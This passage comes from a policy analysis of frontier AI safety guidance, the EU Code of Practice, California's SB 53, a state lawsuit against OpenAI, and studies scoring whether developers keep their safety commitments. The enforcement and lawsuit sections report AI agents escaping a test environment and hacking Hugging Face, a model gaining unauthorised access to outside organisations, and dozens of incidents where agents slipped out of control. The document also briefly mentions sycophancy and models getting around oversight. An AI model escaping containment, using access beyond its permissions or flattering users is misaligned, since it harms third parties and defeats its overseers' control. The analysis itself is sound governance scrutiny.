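Evidence from companies is more limited. In November 2025, four months after the framework came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed published safety policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, had promised one in Seoul in 2024.

When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the danger of misuse and gave vetted security partners access first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of a staged release. The release fits the yellow zone well, but it came three months before their guidance, so the guidance may have followed the company's practice. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, and the document advises developers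 in general without committing Z.AI to anything.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, is an outside evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned. The two agreed the fee in advance, and according to Concordia AI, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The evaluation is a step towards third-party assessment in China, but commissioning it does not mean that DeepSeek has adopted Concordia AI's framework.

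### What each one asks for, and why anyone should listen

| Source | What a developer would have to show | Who decides how much risk is too much | Where its authority comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-1 | Records for up to twenty practices and a public report | The developer | A government agency and two rounds of public comment |
| RAND | Security that would stop a named kind of attacker | The developer, by choosing a level | Technical expertise, and use of the levels by others |
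| SaferAI | A numerical tolerance, paired thresholds and a risk register | Ideally a regulator, for now the developer | Practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | A zone for each risk, and a release decision to match | The framework's red lines, as the developer interprets them | Ties to Chinese developers, and agreement with international scientific reports |

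A developer could combine most of these frameworks. RAND's levels can serve as SaferAI's control indicators, as they do in the Cybench example, and NIST's lists of records would help an auditor check both. The frameworks differ more on what happens when safeguards fall short. SaferAI requires development to stop, Concordia AI and Z.AI suspend the release of the weights, and NIST has the developer decide whether to change or delay its plans.

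SaferAI draws its authority from aviation-style numerical risk targets, which are the most impressive source of authority among the four playbooks and also the most fragile. Aviation regulators can require no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because airlines have flown an enormous number of hours and investigators have studied the crashes. AI developers have no comparable record of disasters, so they are setting similar targets without the data to support them. NIST's authority is weaker in a different way because it depends partly on governments, and one president withdrew the order behind its draft within a week.

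The four groups aren't entirely independent. Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's framework, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI all contributed to *Open Problems*, which treats how developers should define acceptable risk as an open question. NIST, SaferAI and Concordia AI offer no evidence that developers who follow their advice have fewer incidents. All four sets of guidance are voluntary, so a company can ignore any of them unless a law, a contract or a customer makes it binding.

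## The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The EU and California have both given some of this guidance legal weight. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it.

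### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out developers' duties in a few broad sentences. Article 55, for example, requires a developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Act barely explains how. Legislators left the details to a code that experts could write and revise faster than a law.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards while also chairing the International AI Safety Report. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil-society groups and national governments took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised them after each round of comments. The final version was due in early May and came out on 10 July 2025.

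As with the International AI Safety Report, the chairs drafted the Code and participants had no vote. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which civil-society groups criticised as privileged access. The workshops were useful because developers know which tests are feasible, but they gave the regulated companies an extra chance to influence the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. None of the practice syntheses from the Forum, METR or Singapore has received a similar confirmation.

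### Ten commitments on safety and security

The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its ten commitments largely follow the risk-management cycle:

| Commitment | What a signatory does |
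|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes down its whole process for managing severe risks and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| 2. Risk identification | Considers four specified risks, looks for others, and writes scenarios for each |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and keeps watching after release |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decides whether the risks are acceptable, and goes ahead only if they are |
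| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards that hold up against people trying to get around them |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model against theft by outside criminals and insiders, among others |
| 7. Model reports | Sends the AI Office a report on each model that justifies releasing it |
| 8. Responsibility | Says who owns, oversees and checks each risk, and gives them enough resources |
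| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks incidents and reports them by fixed deadlines |
| 10. Documentation | Keeps records, and publishes summaries where these help others assess or reduce the risks |

The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Few company policies had covered manipulation.

A signatory to the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It can send a brief report first and the analysis later, which answers the Forum's objection to short deadlines.

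A developer that signs the Code can point to its framework and model reports when the AI Office asks how it complies. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But under the Code, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another adequate way that it meets them.

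### What a company must write about acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 covers the decision that most earlier guidance left open, which is when a risk becomes too high. A signatory has to set *systemic risk tiers*, which are capability thresholds under another name. Suppose a developer is writing the part of its framework on cyberattacks. Together with the rules on what a framework must contain, Measure 4.1 would produce something like this, with invented entries:

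| What the Code requires | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Tiers that it can measure, based on what the model can do | Tier 1: can break into a small company's network. Tier 2: can break into a well-defended corporate network. Tier 3: can disable a power grid |
| At least one tier that the model hasn't reached | The new model has reached tier 1 |
| The safeguards each tier would need | At tier 2, filters on conversations and identity checks for customers who want hacking tools |
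| A forecast of when a model will go beyond the highest tier reached so far | Tier 2 in four to ten months, if computing power grows as planned |
| How it uses the tiers to decide | Below tier 2, release with standard safeguards. At tier 2, release only after a red team has failed to get past the extra ones |
| Why this keeps the risk acceptable | Criminals can already buy tools that do what a tier 1 model does |
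| A safety margin | Treat tier 2 as reached at a 30% success rate, not 50%, because users may find better prompts after release |

The safety margin has to allow for errors such as incomplete elicitation, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers defeat.

Under Measure 4.2, if the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must not proceed until it has taken steps to make it acceptable, which can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. Unlike the two delay commitments in Anthropic's rewritten policy, this duty doesn't depend on what competitors do.

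The weak spot is the row on why the risk is acceptable. The Code sets no level of acceptable risk, and it allows numerical risk estimates in a developer's tiers but doesn't require them. So a company with lax standards can fill in every row. Unlike under the voluntary policies, though, an official with legal powers can now read the justification and reject it. In the example, the AI Office might well ask for evidence about the tools criminals can already buy.

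### Outside evaluators

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as another model that has already been through the process, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

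If outsiders tested the model, the developer has to include their reports in its model report and explain why it chose those evaluators. If no outsiders tested it, the developer has to justify the exception in writing. If the reason is that it couldn't find an evaluator, it also has to count the missing check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that claimed it couldn't find a biosecurity evaluator, for example, should therefore end up with a wider safety margin.

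This is much firmer than the Forum's advice to use third-party assessments "where appropriate". The developer still chooses the evaluators and initially judges whether a new model is as safe as an old one. The second judgement matters more, because developers now release models every few months and could argue that each differs only slightly from the last. After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought where available. This is close to the access Davies and Bearman asked for, although the developer sets the criteria for who gets it.

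### Who decides what counts as state of the art

Article 55 requires a developer's evaluations to reflect "the state of the art", and the Code applies the same standard to evaluations and to the framework as a whole. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, meaning the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time. A company therefore can't defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals run the same one.

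As a result, a legal duty can become stricter without anyone amending the law. After the Forum recommended testing low-refusal versions in April 2025, it became hard to argue that a biology test on a model's ordinary version was state of the art. The same could happen with monitorability now that OpenAI's tests are public, and a developer that reports nothing on it may have to explain why.

The developer first judges what the state of the art is when it writes its framework, and the AI Office can then challenge that judgement. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep them applying the Code consistently. European standards bodies may eventually write formal standards. A company can contest a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges would presumably rely on experts.

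A lot depends on whether the AI Office can keep up with the research. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will rely on what others publish, so a Forum report on what "most" developers do could become evidence that a practice was feasible and that a company had skipped it.

That gives guidance writers a reason to be careful about calling anything standard. It also gives a company with a better safety method a mixed incentive, since publishing the method raises what is expected of both its rivals and itself. A company ahead on safety might welcome that, but one ahead only on capability probably wouldn't.

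### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have therefore accepted that chapter. An April copy of the list had 28 names, but the eight that have since gone were small organisations to which the chapter probably never applied.

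Meta is the most important developer that hasn't signed the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection has some merit, because the Act doesn't specify risk tiers or 20-day searches for evaluators. But the Act does require developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Meta must do this whether or not it signs. xAI objected to the copyright rules and to other parts it considered harmful to innovation.

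No major Chinese developer has signed the Code either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all publish weights that Europeans can download, so the Code has so far had little influence on the open models that the Singapore Consensus identifies as a concern.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

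The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the recipients. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, found the earlier supervision "very cooperative" but now thinks the AI Office expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

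Two incidents were the first difficult test of the new powers. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office asked both companies for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. These may be the same requests sent in August.

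Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents. The likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development. If the exclusion applies, the Code could cover conduct that the Act doesn't, and the AI Office would find it much harder to punish a signatory for breaking the Code.

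Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. His criticism appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report on the new powers. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act, so the complaint may be about how long the notice took.

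The AI Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties on the most capable models kept their original dates. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

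### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect in January 2026. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) traces it to a report on frontier AI that Newsom had requested.

The heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, calls the approach "trust but verify". Each of these companies must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which is the statute's name for a frontier safety policy. It has to describe how the company:

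- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- secures unreleased model weights
- responds to serious safety incidents
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight
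- governs all this internally and keeps the framework up to date
- incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"

Much of this resembles METR's list, because legislators required the largest companies to publish a document that many companies were already publishing voluntarily. The last item gives documents like NIST's and the Forum's only a weak place in state law, because a company has to describe how it incorporates best practices but doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

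With each new model, these developers also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, which a late amendment removed from public view. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

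| | EU Code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader of the documents | The AI Office | The public |
| Test before release | The developer must judge the risk acceptable | The developer must follow its own framework |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Describe how third parties are used |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

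SB 53 doesn't require a framework to say when the company would halt development or withhold a model, but it does require the company to follow whatever it has published, which makes the company's own wording legally binding. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's policy called for extra protection against misbehaviour by models with high cyber capability. OpenAI read this as covering only models that can also work on their own for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied.

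A dispute like that would once have been about reputation. Now that fines are possible, companies have a reason to write shorter or vaguer policies, which are harder to break. The separate compliance documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with this incentive, though there are more innocent reasons for having them.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, to strengthen the law.

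### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Although the case isn't built around SB 53, the act could still come in indirectly, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

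In the complaint's opening paragraphs, Bonta judges OpenAI's conduct against its own statements, not against published industry practice. He alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its test environment had flaws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

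This is a sensible way to bring the case. To show that a company misled people, a prosecutor needs a statement and conduct that contradicts it, and doesn't have to establish what a careful developer would have done. An argument from industry practice might even have helped OpenAI, because Anthropic had a similar incident the same summer. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has already made a version of that defence, saying the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

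American courts have long been wary of that defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews would have heard about if the tugs had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the company responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution. That case was about negligence, which Bonta doesn't allege, but a court would face a related question in deciding whether OpenAI's interference with the public was unreasonable.

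Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation under the business-practices law from each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but a different count could make it far larger. The orders he wants probably matter more, since they would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

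The claim about misleading statements has the same gap as SB 53, because a company that had promised less would have been harder to sue. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises. If it goes to trial, Bonta could cite the Singapore report and IMDA's framework to show that isolating agents and limiting their access were well-known precautions. OpenAI could reply that these documents are voluntary and give no figure for how much isolation is enough.

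## Do developers follow the guidance?

California's case against OpenAI is about the gap between what the company said and what it did. The same gap makes it hard to tell whether developers follow safety guidance, because "following" can mean four things. With RAND's security levels, for example, a company can cite them in its safety policy, promise to reach level 3, build the defences that level 3 calls for, and suffer fewer thefts because of those defences. Each of the first three can happen without the next.

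Three sets of scores address most of this question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI) scores what companies promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what companies disclose about their practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores both, along with harms that have already happened.

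| Source | Rubric | Range of scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), median 18% | The published policies of 12 companies, and nothing else |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from eight commitments made to the White House from 2023 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), mean 53% | What 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024 |
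| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six areas, graded by seven outside experts | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic), on a scale up to 4.3 | Public information up to 3 June 2026, and survey answers from five of nine companies |

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% and SaferAI gave it 33%, mostly because their rubrics differ. SaferAI asked for roughly what a regulator would expect of an airline, while Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any public document that met a minimum standard. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 15 researchers score companies on 42 practices that the UK government had recommended, and no company got above 82%. These percentages can be used to compare companies scored on the same rubric, but they don't measure how safe any company is.

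### Signing

Signing a commitment is the easiest way for a developer to support guidance, and it is weak evidence that the developer will do more. SaferAI lists six companies that promised a safety policy under the Seoul commitments and hadn't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral has since signed the EU Code, which requires a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute still found no public one in June 2026. Mistral may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it, since the Code doesn't require companies to publish the whole document.

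*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares companies that signed the EU Code with companies that didn't. Of its 39 models, the 18 from signatories averaged 27.6 and the rest averaged 26.3. Nearly all of that small advantage came from documents on how customers may use a model, which a company that sells access needs anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the non-signatories included more research labs that publish their models' weights, but customers can learn very little from a signature.

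### Promises, and how they change

SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' policies from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific ones. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

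A company that copied the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it.

SaferAI isn't a disinterested judge, though, because it wrote the framework that supplied the criteria and helped write the policy of G42, which came third. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. Anthropic's top score is for a policy it has since replaced.

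That replacement is part of a wider pattern, which *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tried to measure by tracing 710 commitments through every public version of twelve companies' policies. Of the changes that mattered, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed these changes in their own announcements or changelogs. Companies left out 30% of them entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

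Some of these omissions may be accidental, because people writing a changelog list only the changes they meant to make. But accidental omissions should be equally common for good and bad changes, so the difference between 70% and 52% suggests that some companies prefer not to publicize weakened commitments.

The 75% figure needs more caution. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu's rules counted it as weakened. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Weakening a commitment can also be reasonable, for example when a company drops a test that turned out to measure nothing.

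Anthropic has the best practice for disclosing policy changes. Since version 2.2 of its policy, it has published a marked-up copy of every revision. Zhu checked one in full and found that it showed all five important changes, whereas Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left out or obscured two. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but neither California nor the EU requires them to list what changed.

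xAI is the clearest case of a promise that didn't hold. A draft of its policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and it did so without the model card that its policy had promised. The final policy came out in August without those thresholds.

### What companies show of their practice

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring what developers do. Two of them independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what each company had published. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion.

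The detailed scores are often more informative than the totals. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no images or audio. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) A company that scored zero published no evidence of protecting its weights, but it may still protect them. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and security teams have good reasons to keep it private. Still, for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could presumably disclose something too.

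The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. This gap doesn't show that the Forum's guidance works, because its main technical reports date from 2025, after the study stopped collecting evidence. Its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to document what they do. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between the first companies to sign, in July 2023 (69%), and the group that signed that September (45%). They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect which companies the commitments suited, and a high score is not evidence that the commitments changed what a company did.

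The Future of Life Institute's reviewers looked at more recent practice and found three gaps that nearly every company shares:

- No company had run a trial of how much its assessed flagship model helps people do harm.
- Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid the outsiders who tested its models.
- Companies said little about risks from using models internally before release. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

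These are specific enough to act on. The overall grades are less reliable, because each reviewer chose how to weigh the indicators and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two indicators also have little to do with anyone's safety guidance. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that fully followed the EU Code could still lose marks for not endorsing that call. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the part on safety policies, so the two sources aren't independent there.

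The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that companies' practices fell below the standard of the EU Code. Reviewers cited missing independent oversight and a lack of measurable thresholds. The panel made this judgement eight months before enforcement began, so it measures how far companies were from the standard and doesn't show that they broke a rule. The audit of disclosures about chains of thought similarly found partial reporting on almost everything.

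### Whether they are safer for it

Nobody has measured whether companies that adopt a practice cause less harm. The closest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms, which cover safety benchmarks, real incidents, privacy and military use. Five of the nine graded companies have published a safety policy. When the grades are converted to numbers, those five average about 1.5 and the other four about 1.0. Without Anthropic, the average for companies with a policy drops to 1.2. Meta, which has a policy, got a D-, while Z.AI and Alibaba, which don't, each got a C-.

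Nine companies are far too few to settle the question, and Meta's products reach many more people than Z.AI's, which gives them more chances to go wrong. But if publishing a policy greatly reduced harm, the gap would probably be clearer.

### Were many recent incidents preventable?

In the executive summary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. In the main text, they claim only that some incidents likely could have been prevented with established methods such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring. They don't list the incidents or say how many they considered.

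To support the claim, an incident should meet three conditions: someone had already published the method, the method had worked elsewhere, and the developer didn't use it properly. A few well-documented cases can be checked against these conditions.

**Sexual images made with Grok.** The index's reviewers cite reports that people used xAI's model to mass-generate child sexual abuse material and to undress people in photographs, including minors. NIST's draft on misuse had already covered such images. According to Bengio and colleagues, most closed models from reputable developers refuse to make them. This case passes all three tests.

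Anthropic employees helped write the paper that warned against grading a model's reasoning, yet the company later found that it had accidentally done so while training Claude Mythos Preview. Reading a small sample of what the grader saw would almost certainly have caught the error. No outsider is known to have been harmed, so this is closer to a near miss, but it shows that a company can know the advice and agree with it without building it into its routine.

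**The attack on Hugging Face.** Isolating agents is among the most common recommendations, and OpenAI follows it in its own coding product. OpenAI replied to California's suit that every major lab has the same problem. That could mean that the whole industry was careless or that containing very capable agents is still unsolved, and a court may determine which. The attack came two months after the Singapore meeting, so the drafters are unlikely to have had it in mind.

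Researchers had explained by 2023 how training a chatbot on users' approval teaches it to pander to them, and OpenAI could have tested for this before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. But it was hard to know to look for this problem, so the case only partly supports the claim.

Other incidents fit it badly. The 2025 competition to get around AI products' safeguards involved companies that used the recommended filters and training. For suicides and other psychological harm, Bengio and colleagues call for new research into fast, broad testing before release, which implies that existing tests miss too much. One of the lawsuits, by the family of Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. If a court agrees, that would be a clear case of a company giving up a protection it had.

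So "some" is right, and "many" is a guess that may be right. The claim gains some weight from who accepted it, since the steering committee included the head of the developers' own Forum. Agreement between the Consensus and the index adds less, because Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj sat on both that committee and the index's panel. A better answer would require asking the three questions about each incident on a list and publishing the count.

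### Why advice goes unused

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts unresolved problems into three kinds. Sometimes the science isn't settled, sometimes new AI practices clash with established risk management, and sometimes everybody agrees and companies still don't do it. The remedies differ, since more research won't help with the third kind. SaferAI's scores help to tell them apart:

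| Area of the policy | Best existing practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and risk officers | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Even the best policies are poor on risk analysis, as one would expect if the methods don't exist yet. Governance methods are well established, since banks have had internal auditors and risk officers for decades. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

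Weak incentives are a much better explanation than cost or immature science for why a company's policy would lack an independent risk officer or auditor. Someone with real independence can delay a release, and the company gets little in return. Cost can't explain the omission, because a risk officer's salary is trivial beside the price of training a frontier model, and immature science can't explain it either. Some companies may have such people and not mention them in the policy, though they would have little reason to hide them.

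The disclosure scores follow the same pattern. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a recognised arrangement for sharing safety information with the government.

Anthropic itself says it rewrote its policy partly because a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. The index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for pausing, where the benefit depends on what other companies do, but it doesn't apply to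 an internal audit, which works whether or not competitors have one.

Cost matters more for trials with human participants, which can need hundreds of people. Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money, as Anthropic found with its own biology trial. The time required helps explain why no company ran such a trial on its flagship model.

Some developers say the evidence isn't good enough to act on. Cohere's policy leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because the company finds studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That criticism is fair for much of the research, and a company that sells business software has less reason than most to worry about such risks. But weak evidence for a danger doesn't rule it out, and the larger developers test for several of these dangers anyway. The index's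 reviewers are also sceptical of some recommended measures. One objects to relying on tools that read a model's internal workings because "detection is not prevention".

Vague advice also plays a part. The White House commitments asked companies to empower their safety teams and protect children without saying what would count as doing so. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting much abuse. Two researchers using the same rubric disagreed on a quarter of the cases, so companies are unlikely to have read the commitments alike. SaferAI also found vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the companies' own policies, often attached to the most expensive promises, like pausing development.

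Incentives therefore seem to best explain why developers don't follow guidance when the method is cheap and well known, as with auditors, changelogs and checks on what a grader sees. For jailbreaks and numerical limits on risk, the methods aren't good enough yet, so a company that falls short on either isn't necessarily negligent.

### What outsiders can't see

Even the best of these studies relies on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute couldn't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this, and it had to assume that their official statements were true. Four companies didn't answer its survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their own policies, partly because no standard external audit exists.

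Companies can also change public documents after publishing them. Zhu found nine policy files that companies had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the listed changes against the earlier text.

The AI Office can demand documents, so it could in principle compare a developer's promise with the records behind it, which nobody working only from public documents can do.

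To find out whether a practice makes anyone safer, researchers would need counts of incidents and near misses from companies that use it and companies that don't, along with how heavily people use each company's models. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI hadn't made public most of the times it lost control of agents during testing.

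## How far these documents resemble clinical guidelines

Companies keep most of their incident records private, so nobody can yet show which safety practices reduce harm. Medical panels often work with limited evidence too, but their method lets readers see how limited it is. The table compares the main guidance documents with WHO's obesity guideline.

| Document and author | Written for | Process | Evidence | Wording | What readers learn about interests | Updating | Legal weight |
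|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO obesity guideline (18-member panel) | Clinicians and health systems | Systematic reviews, then a panel | Randomised trials | Strong or conditional, with a certainty rating | Members' declarations and how WHO handled them | Evidence check every six months | None by itself |
| International AI Safety Report (over 30 researchers) | Policymakers | Expert review, with outside comments | Research of uneven quality | No recommendations | Affiliations, and marks on industry-linked references | Yearly, with shorter updates | None |
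| Singapore Consensus (14-member committee, over 100 contributors) | Funders, policymakers, researchers | Draft from earlier syntheses, then comments | Research papers and incidents | Unranked priorities | Affiliations | Second edition after 14 months | None |
| Singapore report on agents (same meeting) | Agent developers, deployers, cloud platforms | Survey of practice and official guidance, then comments | Company documents, official texts, papers | Direct instructions, all equally firm | Affiliations | First edition | None |
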